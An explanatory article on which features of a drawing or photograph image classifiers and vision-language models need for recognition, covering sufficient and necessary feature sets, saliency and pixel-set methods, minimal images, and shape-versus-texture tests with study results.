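# Which features of a drawing does a vision model need to recognise it?

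## What counts as a minimal identifying feature of a drawing?

A minimal identifying feature of a drawing is a property, or a small group of properties, that is enough for an image-recognition model to name the drawing correctly and includes nothing unnecessary. These models learn to name what a picture shows from very large collections of pictures, but you cannot tell from a correct name which properties of the picture led to it. Searching for such features is part of interpretability, the area of AI research that tries to explain how trained models arrive at their outputs.

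A simple drawing of a cat has pointed ears, whiskers, stripes and an orange fill, and a model labels it "cat". The model might have given the same label to the ears and whiskers alone, drawn in black pen. Or it might have relied on the stripes, in which case it could also label a striped cushion "cat". All four features are attributes, meaning properties of the drawing that a person can describe in words. The ears and whiskers are also parts, because they are nameable pieces of the animal. Before testing which of the four a model needs, one has to define "model", "feature" and "need".

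### The models

An image classifier scores each picture against a fixed list of labels and outputs the label with the highest score. The usual list comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose standard version has 1,000 classes. A classifier cannot output a label that is not on its list. For example, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* that ImageNet has no class for seagulls, so a seagull has to be labelled as something else.

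OpenAI's CLIP doesn't use a fixed list of labels. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. One half of CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other half turns a text into a list of the same length. Training moves the lists for an image and its own caption closer together and the lists for mismatched pairs further apart. To classify the cat drawing, a user enters candidate labels, such as "a drawing of a cat" and "a drawing of a fox", and CLIP picks the label whose list is closest to the drawing's. The user can change the candidate labels without retraining the model.

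Chatbots that accept pictures answer in free text. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides such a model into a visual encoder, which converts the image into a sequence of number lists; a language model, which generates text; and a fusion mechanism, which feeds the visual information into the language model. Given the drawing, the model might produce "a cat", "an orange tabby" or "a cartoon animal", and somebody has to decide which of these count as "cat". The term "vision-language model" covers both these systems and CLIP, since both relate images to text.

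All of these models process a picture in stages, and the numbers they compute along the way are called activations. An embedding is a list of activations that represents a whole picture, a piece of it or a text. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, divide a classifier into an encoder, which turns pixels into an embedding, and a head, which turns the embedding into a label. An embedding can be thought of as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and many researchers assume that some directions in that space correspond to properties that people can name. If one direction corresponds to whiskers, the angle between it and the drawing's embedding measures how strongly the model represents whiskers. To find such a direction, Canizales and colleagues simply average CLIP's embeddings of sentences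 that mention the property. After learning a mapping between a classifier's embeddings and CLIP's, a researcher can look for whiskers inside the classifier even if it has no label for them.

### Three meanings of "feature"

In much of the technical literature, a feature is an input value, which for an image means a pixel. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) uses the word this way in its image experiments, where an explanation is a mask that picks out the important pixels. Saliency maps use the same unit, marking how much each pixel or region contributed to the answer. For the cat drawing, the result might be a bright patch near the top of the head. The patch could matter as an ear, a sharp corner or a bit of orange, but the pixels alone do not show which.

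In everyday speech, a feature of a drawing is an attribute, such as the ears or the fill. In interpretability research, a feature is a unit or direction inside a model that becomes active for some kind of input, whether or not people have a word for that input.

Researchers often conflate the last two meanings. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recommend philosophers' distinction between the "vehicle", which is the thing inside the system that carries information, and the "content", which is what the information is about. The drawn whiskers are content, and a direction in the model that responds to whiskers is a vehicle. The distinction matters because a model could contain an internal feature for whiskers without using it to answer "cat". It could also rely on an internal feature that matches nothing a person would point to in the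 drawing.

The internal sense of "feature" has no settled definition. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, linear directions and components of circuits (small subnetworks that produce a particular behaviour) among the things researchers call features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) is stricter, counting an internal structure as a feature only if its activity both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. A direction that merely becomes active whenever whiskers appear would fail this test. Even a direction that passes may be only one of several ways the model represents whiskers.

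A concept is a human-understandable property as the model represents it, so it links the drawing to the inside of the model. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) thought concepts were too difficult to define precisely, so in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* they set three requirements instead. First, a concept should be meaningful on its own, and different people should attach similar meanings to it, which is true of a group of pixels that shows an ear but not of a single pixel. Second, it should be coherent, so that its examples look like one another and unlike examples of other concepts, as patches of black and white stripes do. Third, it should be important, by which they mean that its presence is necessary for predicting the class correctly.

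They tested the first two demands on people. Their method cuts photographs into segments and groups the segments that produce similar activations. Thirty participants picked the odd one out of six images correctly 99% of the time with the automatically grouped segments, and 97% of the time with concepts that humans had labelled. But when participants had to describe a group in one word, only 56% on average chose the most common word or a synonym of it. People recognised that the segments belonged together more reliably than they agreed on a name for them, which is a problem if the features have to be described in words.

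For the class "basketball", the most important concept was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues looked through 50 of the training photographs and found a jersey in 48. The feature a model uses to identify an object therefore need not be part of that object. If most cats in the training pictures sat on sofas, a model might recognise cats partly by the sofa and not only by features such as their ears.

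### Sufficient, necessary, minimal and smallest

A set of attributes is sufficient if the model still classifies the drawing as "cat" when the other attributes are removed or varied. An attribute is necessary if removing only that attribute changes the classification.

Suppose a model labels a drawing "cat" if and only if it has either ears and whiskers, or whiskers, stripes and an orange fill. A drawing with all four features meets both conditions. Ears and whiskers together are sufficient for the label. Ears are not necessary, because the other three features are also sufficient. Whiskers are necessary, because both conditions require them, but they are not sufficient on their own.

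A sufficient set is minimal if removing any member would make it insufficient. For the imaginary model, ears, whiskers and stripes form a sufficient set but not a minimal one, because the stripes are unnecessary. Ears plus whiskers is minimal, and is also the smallest sufficient set. Whiskers, stripes and orange fill form a larger set that is also minimal. The phrase "the minimal identifying feature" is therefore slightly misleading, since one drawing can have several minimal sets of different sizes. The counterpart of a minimal sufficient set is a contrastive set, a minimal set of attributes whose removal changes the answer. The whiskers alone form one, and the ears and stripes together form another.

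Authors use "minimal" in different senses. Canizales and colleagues use it for a set that cannot shrink any further. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, use it for the smallest set of all. Calling a set the smallest is a much stronger claim because it requires ruling out every smaller combination, including combinations of entirely different attributes.

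*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of how people explain things, has an example that separates sufficient causes from necessary ones. Some beetles grow unusually long wings at certain temperatures if they carry either of two mutations. Either mutation is sufficient in combination with the temperature, and neither is necessary. The temperature is necessary, like the whiskers in the drawing. According to one view in the survey, people prefer necessary causes as explanations, so someone who asks why the model classified the drawing as a cat may want to hear about the whiskers. Someone who wants the simplest recognisable drawing needs both the whiskers and the feature paired with them.

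*An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues, 2024) shows the same gap in a real classifier. Its "concepts" are properties of the picture itself, whatever the model does with them, so they are attributes. In its scores, c is 1 if a picture has the property and −1 if it does not, and h is 1 if the model assigns the class and −1 if it does not. The necessity score is the average of c over the pictures that the model puts in the class, E[c | h = 1]. The sufficiency score is the average of h over the pictures that have the property, E[h | c = 1]. Both scores run from −1 to 1.

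They applied the scores to ResNet-18, a standard classifier, and to the 13 ImageNet classes in the cat family, Felidae. Being a feline is necessary for the label "Persian cat" or "cheetah", because nearly all the pictures that get these labels show felines. It is not sufficient, since a feline may be a lion. When the question is whether the model gives any feline label at all, being a Persian cat is sufficient but not necessary, because a cheetah would do as well. The irrelevant property "wolf" scored low, as it should.

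This was a check that the scores behave sensibly, and an accurate classifier would almost certainly pass it. The scores are also weak evidence about parts, because they count how often a property and an answer occur together. If every picture that a model labels "cat" contains whiskers, whiskers get a perfect score for necessity even if the model ignores them. Testing whether the model uses the whiskers requires erasing them from the pictures.

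Ghorbani and colleagues did nearly the reverse, pasting segments from the four most important concepts of a class at random positions on a blank image, so that a zebra became loose patches of stripes. For 20 of the 100 classes they studied, the photograph classifier Inception-V3 still correctly labelled more than 80% of these collages. For those classes, the pieces are nearly sufficient even when they aren't arranged into an animal or object. In many other classes the classifier mislabelled most collages, so we can't assume that the same holds for a cat.

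### Three choices behind every answer

A claim that ears and whiskers are sufficient is incomplete unless it specifies the model. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* discusses a study in which researchers cropped or blurred photographs until more than half of the human participants could no longer name the object. At that limit, a tiny further reduction lowered the share of people who recognised the object by 0.71. For machine vision algorithms, the average drop on the same crops was only 0.14, with wide variation. This suggests that the details that made the difference for people mattered much less to the algorithms. The researchers chose the crops to sit at the human limit, though, so the algorithms could still have a sharp limit of their own elsewhere. A set of features that is minimal for a person may be too small for a model, or larger than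 the model needs, and two models may differ in the same way.

The answer also depends on the alternatives. Pointed ears may be enough to pick "cat" over "teapot", "bridge" and "violin", but they will hardly separate a cat from a fox or a lynx. Kisel and colleagues measured how much this matters with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 625 ImageNet photographs:

| Labels on offer | Correct answers |
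|---|---|
| The right label and three random ones | 99.62% |
| The right label and three that are easy to confuse with it | 90.66% |
| All 1,000 labels | 74.69% |

Some of the last drop comes from errors in ImageNet's labels. Against Kisel and colleagues' corrected labels, the score with all 1,000 labels rises to 81.32%. The rest of the drop comes from the list of labels the model chooses from, so an experimenter can make a set of attributes look sufficient by offering easy alternatives.

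Leaving out the list does not remove the problem, because researchers then have to match free answers to labels. Earlier studies searched the model's answer for the exact class name, and models seemed to do worse without a list. Kisel and colleagues instead chose the class name whose text embedding was closest to the answer. With this method, two of the four models they tested both ways did better without the list.

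The third choice is how to treat the attributes outside the set. To test whether ears and whiskers are enough, the tester must decide what to do with the stripes and the orange fill. Bassan and colleagues distinguish three approaches, which also apply to a drawing. The tester can replace the fill with a fixed neutral value, such as white. The tester can draw colours at random and require the answer to stay "cat" with high probability. Or the tester can require "cat" for every colour within some range, which is the strictest test and the hardest to carry out. A set that passes with a white fill may fail with a green one. The altered picture may also be so unlike anything in the training data that the model fails more because the picture is strange than because the stripes are missing.

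Removal is also the more lenient test in another respect. In *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026) prove that keeping a label when everything else is deleted is a strictly weaker property than keeping it whatever is added. In a film review, for example, "great" signals a positive opinion on its own, but "not great" signals a negative one. They found cases like this, where one item contains another with a different label, in nine of ten datasets of molecules, proteins and texts. Pictures of a fixed size avoid this problem in principle, because no complete picture of that size contains another, so the whole picture always counts as a sufficient set. A drawing stored as a list of strokes is more like a sentence, because anyone can add a stroke. Ears and whiskers might be enough for "cat" on an empty page, but not after somebody draws a mane around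 them.

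## Why does a map of important pixels not answer the question?

People who want to know why an image model gave a certain answer often start with a saliency map. For the cat drawing, the map shows roughly where the evidence for the model's answer is, but not which attributes of that area the model used.

### How to make a saliency map

Some methods make the map from gradients. A classifier computes a score S for the label "cat" from the pixel values x₁, x₂ and so on. The gradient ∂S/∂xᵢ measures how fast the score would change if pixel i became slightly lighter or darker. A program can compute it for every pixel in one backward pass through the network from the score. In the simplest version, the program ignores the signs and displays large values as bright spots.

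A bright spot marks a pixel where a tiny change would alter the score a lot, which is not quite the same as a pixel the model relied on. If the model already classifies the drawing as a cat with very high confidence, a small change to the ears may hardly move the score, so the ears will look unimportant.

Integrated Gradients, a widely used refinement, deals with this by fading from a baseline picture, such as a completely black one, to the real picture. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the total change in the pixel:

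contribution of pixel i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × (average of ∂S/∂xᵢ between the baseline and the picture)

Here bᵢ is the pixel's value in the baseline. In a line drawing with pure black lines, a black baseline makes xᵢ − bᵢ zero for every pixel of the lines, so those pixels all get a contribution of zero. With a white baseline, the lines can get a contribution but the white paper can't.

Grad-CAM also uses gradients, but takes them at a late stage of the network, where the activations form a coarse grid over the picture, so its maps show blurry regions rather than single pixels.

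The other approach is to slide a grey square over the drawing and record how far the score for "cat" falls at each position. If the score drops from 0.9 to 0.3 when the square hides the left ear, that region gets a value of 0.6. Covering a picture of 224 × 224 pixels with a square 16 pixels wide, moved 16 pixels at a time, takes 196 runs of the model. This needs no access to the inside of the model, but it can miss evidence that occurs twice. If one ear is enough for the model to recognise the cat, hiding either ear alone doesn't lower the score, and the map marks neither. LIME, another common tool, reduces this problem by hiding many combinations of regions and fitting a simple model that estimates a weight for each region.

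Two models that give the same answers can also get different maps. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, discuss a test called input invariance, which adds a constant to every pixel value and adjusts the network's first layer to cancel the shift. The new network behaves exactly like the old one, so a good method should produce the same map for both. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the score back through the layers to the pixels, does not always do so.

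Even a map that passes this test only grades pixels by importance, so it doesn't specify a set of pixels to test for sufficiency. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* therefore rescales each map to run from 0 to 1 and keeps only the pixels above some threshold. An experimenter can then check how well those pixels preserve the model's output, though the result depends on the threshold.

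### Minimal sets of pixels

Kelly and Chockler define sets of pixels directly. Their experiments use photographs, and masking a pixel means replacing its value with zero. They distinguish four kinds of set:

- A sufficient set is a minimal sufficient set made of pixels. The program tests it by masking everything else.
- A necessary set is a contrastive set made of pixels. The program tests it by masking the set and leaving the rest visible.
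- A complete set passes both tests, and no smaller part of it does.
- Adjustment pixels are the extra pixels that bring the model's confidence from its value on the complete set to its value on the whole picture.

The adjustment pixels are needed because a model's confidence can change greatly while its label stays the same. ResNet50, a standard classifier, labelled one photograph "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6. Its confidence was 0.04 on the sufficient set alone and about 0.76 on the complete set, higher than on the full photograph. The adjustment pixels brought it back down to 0.6, although ResNet50 also labelled those pixels "washbasin" on their own. To rule out very weak matches, a user can require the sufficient set to keep at least a fraction δ of the original confidence. With δ = 0.5, the washbasin set would need a confidence of at least 0.3.

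Kelly and Chockler prove that deciding whether a set meets these definitions is co-NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Their program approximates the sets as follows:

1. It classifies the picture and records the label and the confidence.
2. It ranks the pixels by an estimate of their causal influence on the label, which it gets from a tool called ReX.
3. It takes one fully masked copy of the picture and one untouched copy. Going down the ranking, it reveals each pixel in the masked copy and masks the same pixel in the other.
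4. It stops when the first copy gets the original label with enough confidence and the second copy gets a different label. The revealed pixels are the approximate complete set.
5. It adds further pixels until the confidence matches the original to four decimal places. If the confidence is too high it adds pixels from the bottom of the ranking, and if it is too low, from the top.

Across three classifiers and three collections of photographs, the sufficient sets contained 2,173 pixels on average, or about 4% of the picture. Restoring the original confidence as well took about 53% of the picture. Much of the picture outside the 4% therefore affects the model's confidence, but a person who sees only the 4% might conclude that the model ignores nearly everything else.

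The size of the sufficient sets also depends on which tool ranks the pixels. With LIME's ranking, the sets took up about 14% of the picture. With Grad-CAM's, they averaged 2,561 pixels for ResNet50 but 30,465 for Swin_t, a classifier with a different architecture. ReX found small sufficient sets for both classifiers, so most of the 30,465 pixels were probably unnecessary.

A sufficient set of pixels can even stop producing the right label when more of the picture becomes visible. ResNet50 correctly labelled a photograph of a ladybird from a small set of its pixels. When Kelly and Chockler revealed at most 20 more, the model changed its label to "eft", a young newt. It labelled the whole photograph correctly.

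A photograph usually has more than one minimal sufficient set of patches, so a picture of one set leaves out the alternatives. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) searched ImageNet photographs for these sets. For the classifier VGGNet, its narrower search found an average of 1.72 sets per photograph that had no patch in common, and 4.18 when the sets could share one patch. The figures for a ResNet were 1.66 and 3.27.

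Different models need different pixels. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) found in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* that the size and position of minimal pixel sets differ between architectures. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) reports the same for two newer classifiers, ViT-S/16 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, whose sufficient regions often differed even though the regions preserved the two models' outputs about equally well.

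### Several attributes in the same place

Even if all these technical problems were solved and a program could find exactly the right pixels, it would still not have found the attribute.

One of Kelly and Chockler's photographs shows a colobus monkey. When they masked the complete set, ResNet50's label changed to "guenon", a different monkey. The set covered the face, and they concluded that the model is "clearly relying on the muzzle or snout". That may well be right, but masking those pixels removes the colour of the muzzle, the texture of the fur and the outline of the nose all at once, so the test can't separate their effects. To find out whether the colour mattered, someone would have to recolour the muzzle without changing its shape.

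*Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* describes an experiment in which a ResNet-50 learned to tell closed outlines from open ones. The drawings had black lines on a grey background, with shorter stray lines as distractors. The network classified 99.95% of new drawings of this kind correctly, but its accuracy fell to around chance when the researchers changed the colour or width of the lines. People, by contrast, scored 88% with black lines and 91% with white ones. A saliency map that highlighted the outline would have been correct, since the network had to judge the outline, but it would not have shown that the network only worked when the outline was black and had the usual width.

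The same researchers also show how a map can suggest an attribute, though confirming it took knowledge of the drawings and a further experiment. They trained BagNet-33, a network that judges a picture only by patches of 33 × 33 pixels, which makes each patch's contribution easy to see. It reached nearly 90% accuracy. Its most decisive patches often showed the loose end of a short line. This was useful because all the distractors in the training drawings had longer lines, so a short line with a loose end had to belong to an open outline. The researchers then tried drawings whose distractors included short lines. BagNet failed on these and the ResNet-50 did well, so the loose ends explained BagNet's answers but probably not the ResNet-50's.

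If a drawing were stored as strokes, you could mark important strokes instead of pixels. That would separate a whisker from the cheek behind it, but it wouldn't separate the whisker's colour from its shape.

Other attributes don't have a region of their own. If an artist paints the whole cat in watercolour, the style is everywhere in the picture. If the head is as large as the body, that proportion depends on both and isn't located in either. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) isolates arrangement by using pairs of synthetic pictures made from the same small patches. The patches depict one kind of object in one order and a different kind in another, so a model can only get both right if it takes the arrangement into account. A map could highlight every patch in both pictures without showing how the arrangements differ. The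 86 models compared varied widely on this task. The best included DINOv2, which learned from pictures without labels, and SigLIP2 and EVA-CLIP, which learned to match pictures with text. High-scoring models could no longer do the task when the researchers stopped them from combining information across long distances in the picture.

Blank areas are a special problem in drawings because they contain most of the pixels and also carry shape. A line only has an outline if the area next to it is empty. In the smallest possible example, a single blank pixel in the border of a square makes the square open instead of closed. *Can Machines Really See Objects in Images?* (2026) tested whether ResNets and vision transformers could tell such open squares from closed ones. The models did this well in small images, but above a certain image size their accuracy fell to the level of guessing. More data and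 larger models only moved that limit.

When a program searches for a minimal set of pixels in a black drawing on white paper, the result depends on the masking colour and isn't a fact about the model. If the program masks pixels with white, masking the gap in the square changes nothing, because the gap is already white. The same is true of all the blank paper, so the program will report that only the lines matter. If it masks with black, masking the lines changes nothing, and it will report that only the paper matters.

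### Minimal recognisable images

Shimon Ullman and colleagues ran a similar search on people in a 2016 study, described in *Full interpretation of minimal images* (Ben-Yosef, Assif and Ullman, 2017). They began with greyscale pictures of objects such as a horse, a ship and an eye, each 50 × 50 samples. If people recognised a picture, the researchers made five reduced versions of it. Four each had 20% cropped away at a different corner, and the fifth had a 20% lower resolution. They showed these versions to new people and reduced the recognisable ones again. A crop counted as minimal if at least half of the viewers could name it but fewer than half could name any of its five reduced versions. Each person saw only one crop of each picture, so that nobody could recognise a fragment from having seen more of it before. The study therefore needed thousands of participants.

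The minimal crops averaged only about 15 samples in size. One more small reduction caused the 71-point fall in human recognition, but machine vision algorithms did not show the same fall. The algorithms included a model of the brain's visual system and deep networks from the first half of the 2010s. This difference does not necessarily mean that networks lack the kind of sharp limit that people have.

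*Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) later showed that networks do have many fragile crops of their own, which they recognise but fail on after a slight change. These crops differ from the human ones in size and location, and in how often and how sharply accuracy drops. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* then repeated the human procedure with BagNet-33 instead of people. Each step kept the smaller crop that BagNet-33 recognised best, until the network's probability for the right label fell below 0.5 for every smaller version. On the pictures from the 2016 study, the last step lowered that probability by 0.99 on average. This test was stricter than the original because it measured the drop to the best-recognised smaller version, while the 2016 study used the worst.

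The earlier difference between people and machines came largely from testing machines on fragments that researchers had chosen for people. At least one network, BagNet-33, can be as sensitive to a small loss as people are when tested on different fragments. BagNet-33 is unusual because it only uses small patches, and other networks may have less sharp limits.

A classifier returns only a label for its minimal crop, but people can also describe what they see in theirs. Ben-Yosef and colleagues report that people who recognised a minimal crop could name several things inside it. In a small crop of a man in a suit, for instance, they identified the knot of the tie and the edges of the neck and shirt. Because a minimal crop contains nothing unnecessary, the researchers propose that all of these parts contribute to recognition. That hypothesis is about people, but it supplies a list of candidate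 parts.

Similar differences appear with video. In *Human–AI Divergence in Ego-Centric Action Recognition under Spatial and Spatiotemporal Manipulations* (2026), over 3,000 people viewed minimal crops of videos filmed from the viewpoint of the person acting. Recognition fell sharply when a further reduction removed cues such as a hand touching an object. Scrambling the order of events often had little effect on the model in the study, Side4Video, although this varied with the kind of action.

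### Sufficient pixels without meaning

The pixels that suffice for a classifier may not contain any nameable part. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, studied networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. Their program masked whichever pixel reduced the network's confidence least, then did the same with the remaining pixels, over and over. They kept the last 5% of the pixels, about 51 out of 1,024, and masked the rest. The table gives the accuracy of networks that had learned from whole photographs:

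| Network | Whole photographs | Selected 5% of pixels | Random 5% of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.52% | 92.48% | 9.98% |
| ResNet18 | 95.17% | 94.76% | 10.08% |
| VGG16 | 93.69% | 93.27% | 10.02% |

The networks assigned slightly higher confidence to the selected pixels than to the whole photographs. To people, the selected pixels looked like scattered dots. Four participants named the object correctly in 19.2% of cases, where guessing would give 10%. Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, meaning that a model treats pixels as strong evidence for a class when they contain nothing a person would consider relevant.

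The human test is also relevant to whether marked pixels help people predict a model. Carter and colleagues used only photographs that the networks had classified correctly with at least 99% confidence, so naming the object amounted to predicting the network's answer. People who saw only the pixels that were enough for the network were wrong four times out of five. But there were only four participants, and users of a saliency map normally see the whole picture beside it, which makes the answer much easier to guess. Users struggle to predict what the model will do with the next picture, and this experiment did not test that.

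To test whether the original networks were simply overconfident about strange input, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on only the selected pixels. The new networks reached between 92% and 95% accuracy on selected pixels from photographs they had not seen, which suggests that the pixels contain patterns that really do correlate with the classes.

I would not put all of that accuracy down to the photographs.

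The original network's prediction influenced which pixels were selected, so their positions alone could reveal the class, and a new network could learn to identify the class from them. The positions of random pixels can't reveal the class, and networks trained on a random 5% of pixels reached only 50% to 54% accuracy. That is still about five times better than guessing, so even a few scattered pixels carry some information about the class.

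The selected pixels were also specific to the network that selected them. One ResNet18 classified its own selection with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18, trained separately on the same photographs, classified that selection with 25.8% accuracy. If the pixels had shown something like a pair of ears, the second network would probably have done better.

On ImageNet, the classifier Inception v3 needed about 9% of a photograph on average to reach 90% confidence. Many of these pixels were near the border, away from the object. For "pizza" they were concentrated on the plate and the table, and for "giant panda" they included bamboo. A person can name bamboo, unlike the scattered dots in CIFAR-10. All of these networks are old and were trained on photographs, so the percentages may be quite different for a current vision-language model given a drawing.

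Evidence conflicts on whether the size of the sufficient set shows how reliable an answer is. Carter and colleagues found smaller sufficient sets for misclassified pictures than for correctly classified ones, while Kelly, Chanchal and Blake found larger ones. The studies used different models and pictures, and until someone explains the discrepancy, a small set alone is not a good reason to distrust an answer.

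### Adding "what" to "where"

Carter and colleagues see the strange results as a reason to use pixel methods. If a model relies on meaningless dots, a faithful explanation has to show those dots, and a method that favours explanations people find sensible would hide the problem. Methods that look for minimal sets of concepts can only report concepts in their vocabulary, which had between 150 and 300 entries in Canizales and colleagues' experiments. Pixel methods don't need a vocabulary. They also work on the actual input, so anyone who can run the model can mask the same pixels and check that the label stays the same.

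These are good reasons to use pixel methods for discovering that a model relies on the wrong thing, but describing what it relies on takes more than a pixel map. Concept relevance propagation is one attempt to describe it. The method extends layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score for "cat" back through the network, giving each unit a share according to its contribution, until every pixel has a share. The extension does the same but, at a chosen layer, keeps only the shares that pass through one channel, a group of units that respond to the same pattern in different places. This produces a separate map for each channel. The program then collects other pictures in which that channel contributed strongly, so that a person can work out what it responds to.

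The maps for two channels might both highlight the cat's ears. The example pictures for one channel show pointed shapes in many colours, and those for the other show orange objects of many shapes. An ordinary saliency map would merge the two into one red patch. With separate maps, you can guess that both the outline and the fill colour contributed.

What a channel represents remains a guess, because a person has to name each group of examples, and a channel may respond to several unrelated things. A large contribution also doesn't mean that an attribute is sufficient or necessary. Even if the orange channel contributed strongly, the model might still answer "cat" when the ears are green, which can be tested by recolouring them.

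## How can one test whether a model needs colour, texture or shape?

Recolouring the cat's ears changes only one attribute of the drawing, so if the model's answer changes, the colour is the obvious cause. Researchers have run tests of this kind for colour, texture and shape, mostly on photographs. Texture here means fine detail that repeats across a surface, such as fur or brickwork. Shape means the contours and how they fit together, from the outline of the whole animal to the edge of one ear. The distinction between texture and shape isn't sharp. For example, one bottle has a shape, but researchers in this field would call a picture packed with bottles a texture.

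There are two main kinds of test. A cue-conflict test uses a picture with the shape of one class and the texture of another, and records which class the model predicts. (A "cue" is an attribute that helps with recognition.) A suppression test weakens one attribute of an ordinary picture and measures how much accuracy is left. Both change the picture, whereas concept erasure changes the model's activations. The two kinds of test have led to opposite conclusions about the same networks.

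### A cat with the skin of an elephant

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues built the cue-conflict test that most later work uses or disputes. Convolutional neural networks (CNNs), such as ResNet-50 and VGG-16, are classifiers that scan a picture with small filters.

They started with 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, bicycle and oven, and with 48 pictures of textures, three per category. They kept only pictures that all four CNNs classified correctly. A style-transfer program then redrew the objects with the fine detail of the textures, producing 1,280 hybrids. One has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, and ResNet-50 labelled it "Indian elephant" with 64% confidence.

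The usual score counts the answers that match the shape, nₛ, and the answers that match the texture, nₜ:

shape share = nₛ / (nₛ + nₜ)

The shape share excludes answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. It was 95.9% for ten people who saw the hybrids briefly and 22.1% for ResNet-50. The other three CNNs ranged from 17.2% (VGG-16) to 42.9% (AlexNet).

Geirhos and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. The network's shape share rose to 81%. The architecture therefore doesn't force a network to rely on texture, and the ordinary training photographs must have encouraged it.

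### Preferring a cue and needing it

A model that follows texture when texture and shape conflict may not need texture to recognise an object. Suppose a model adds up points for each label. A cat's outline gives 3 points to "cat", cat fur gives 1 point to "cat", and elephant skin gives 4 points to "elephant". The model outputs the label with the most points, as long as that label has at least 2. It outputs "elephant" for a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, but it still outputs "cat" for the outline alone.

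The model gives a cat's outline filled with elephant skin 4 points for "elephant" and 3 for "cat", so a cue-conflict test would class the model as texture-biased. An ordinary cat gets 4 points for "cat". Removing only the fur lowers this to 3, and the model still answers "cat". Removing only the outline lowers it to 1, and the model gives no answer. The model therefore needs shape but not texture to recognise a cat, even though it follows texture when the two conflict.

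The shape share also does not measure how well a model uses either cue. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that names the shape correctly in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% with one that names them correctly in 80% and 20%. Both have a shape share of 80%.

Actual results on the hybrids are closer to those of the weaker model. When the CNNs that Kim and colleagues tested could choose from all of ImageNet's labels, on average they named the shape in 4% of the pictures, the texture in 21%, and neither in about three quarters. People also struggled with the textures. On a scale from 0 (chance agreement) to 1 (full agreement), agreement among participants was 0.73 for the shapes but only 0.29 for the textures.

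Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise further problems. The texture pictures also contain colours and bits of outline, so a model that gives the "texture" answer may be responding to those instead. Style transfer applies the texture to the background as well as the object, so the texture fills more of the picture than the shape does. The participants in the 2018 study answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have made them more likely to choose by shape.

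Kim and colleagues replaced the hybrids with separate pictures that show only a shape or only a texture. They found the correct label's rank r in the model's full ranking and averaged 1/r over the pictures, so a correct label in second place scores 1/2. By this measure, texture accounts for 0.49 of ResNet-50's combined shape and texture score, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict pictures. The even balance may be partly due to the choice of categories, since they picked ten that people recognise mainly by shape and ten mainly by texture. The test also measures only whether a cue is enough on its own, not whether the model needs it when the rest of the picture is there.

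### Weakening one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues tested need more directly. They took 16 everyday categories with 50 photographs each, mostly the ones that a ResNet50 had classified most confidently, and altered them in four ways:

- To weaken global shape, a program cuts the photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffles the nine tiles. An ear can survive inside a tile, but the animal comes apart.
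- To weaken local shape, it shuffles the 36 tiles of a 6 × 6 grid. Each tile is about 37 pixels wide, so the cuts often run through ears and eyes.
- To weaken texture, a bilateral filter replaces each pixel with an average of the pixels around it, giving more weight to those of a similar colour. This smooths fur but keeps strong edges.
- To remove colour, it converts the photograph to greyscale.

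They also used 800 ImageNet photographs to check what the shape and texture operators destroy. They scored texture with two measures of fine detail and shape with two measures of how well the edges matched the original, with 1 meaning no loss. The bilateral filter left texture at 0.52 and shape at 0.80. Shuffling 36 tiles left texture at 1.00 and shape at 0.18. Each operator mainly damaged what it was meant to, but the filter removed less of the texture than the shuffling removed of the shape.

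Twenty people took part, and none saw more than one version of the same photograph. They saw each image for 200 milliseconds, then chose one of 16 written category names or clicked "not clear". A model's answer counted as correct only if the model gave the right category a probability above 0.5.

The result is a relative accuracy:

relative accuracy = accuracy on the altered photographs / accuracy on the originals

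A ResNet50 with basic training classified 95.4% of the originals correctly, or about 763 out of 800. In greyscale it got about 705 right. Dividing 705 by 763 gives 0.924, so it kept 92.4% of its accuracy without colour. The table shows this percentage for people and some of the models:

| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
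| ResNet50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |
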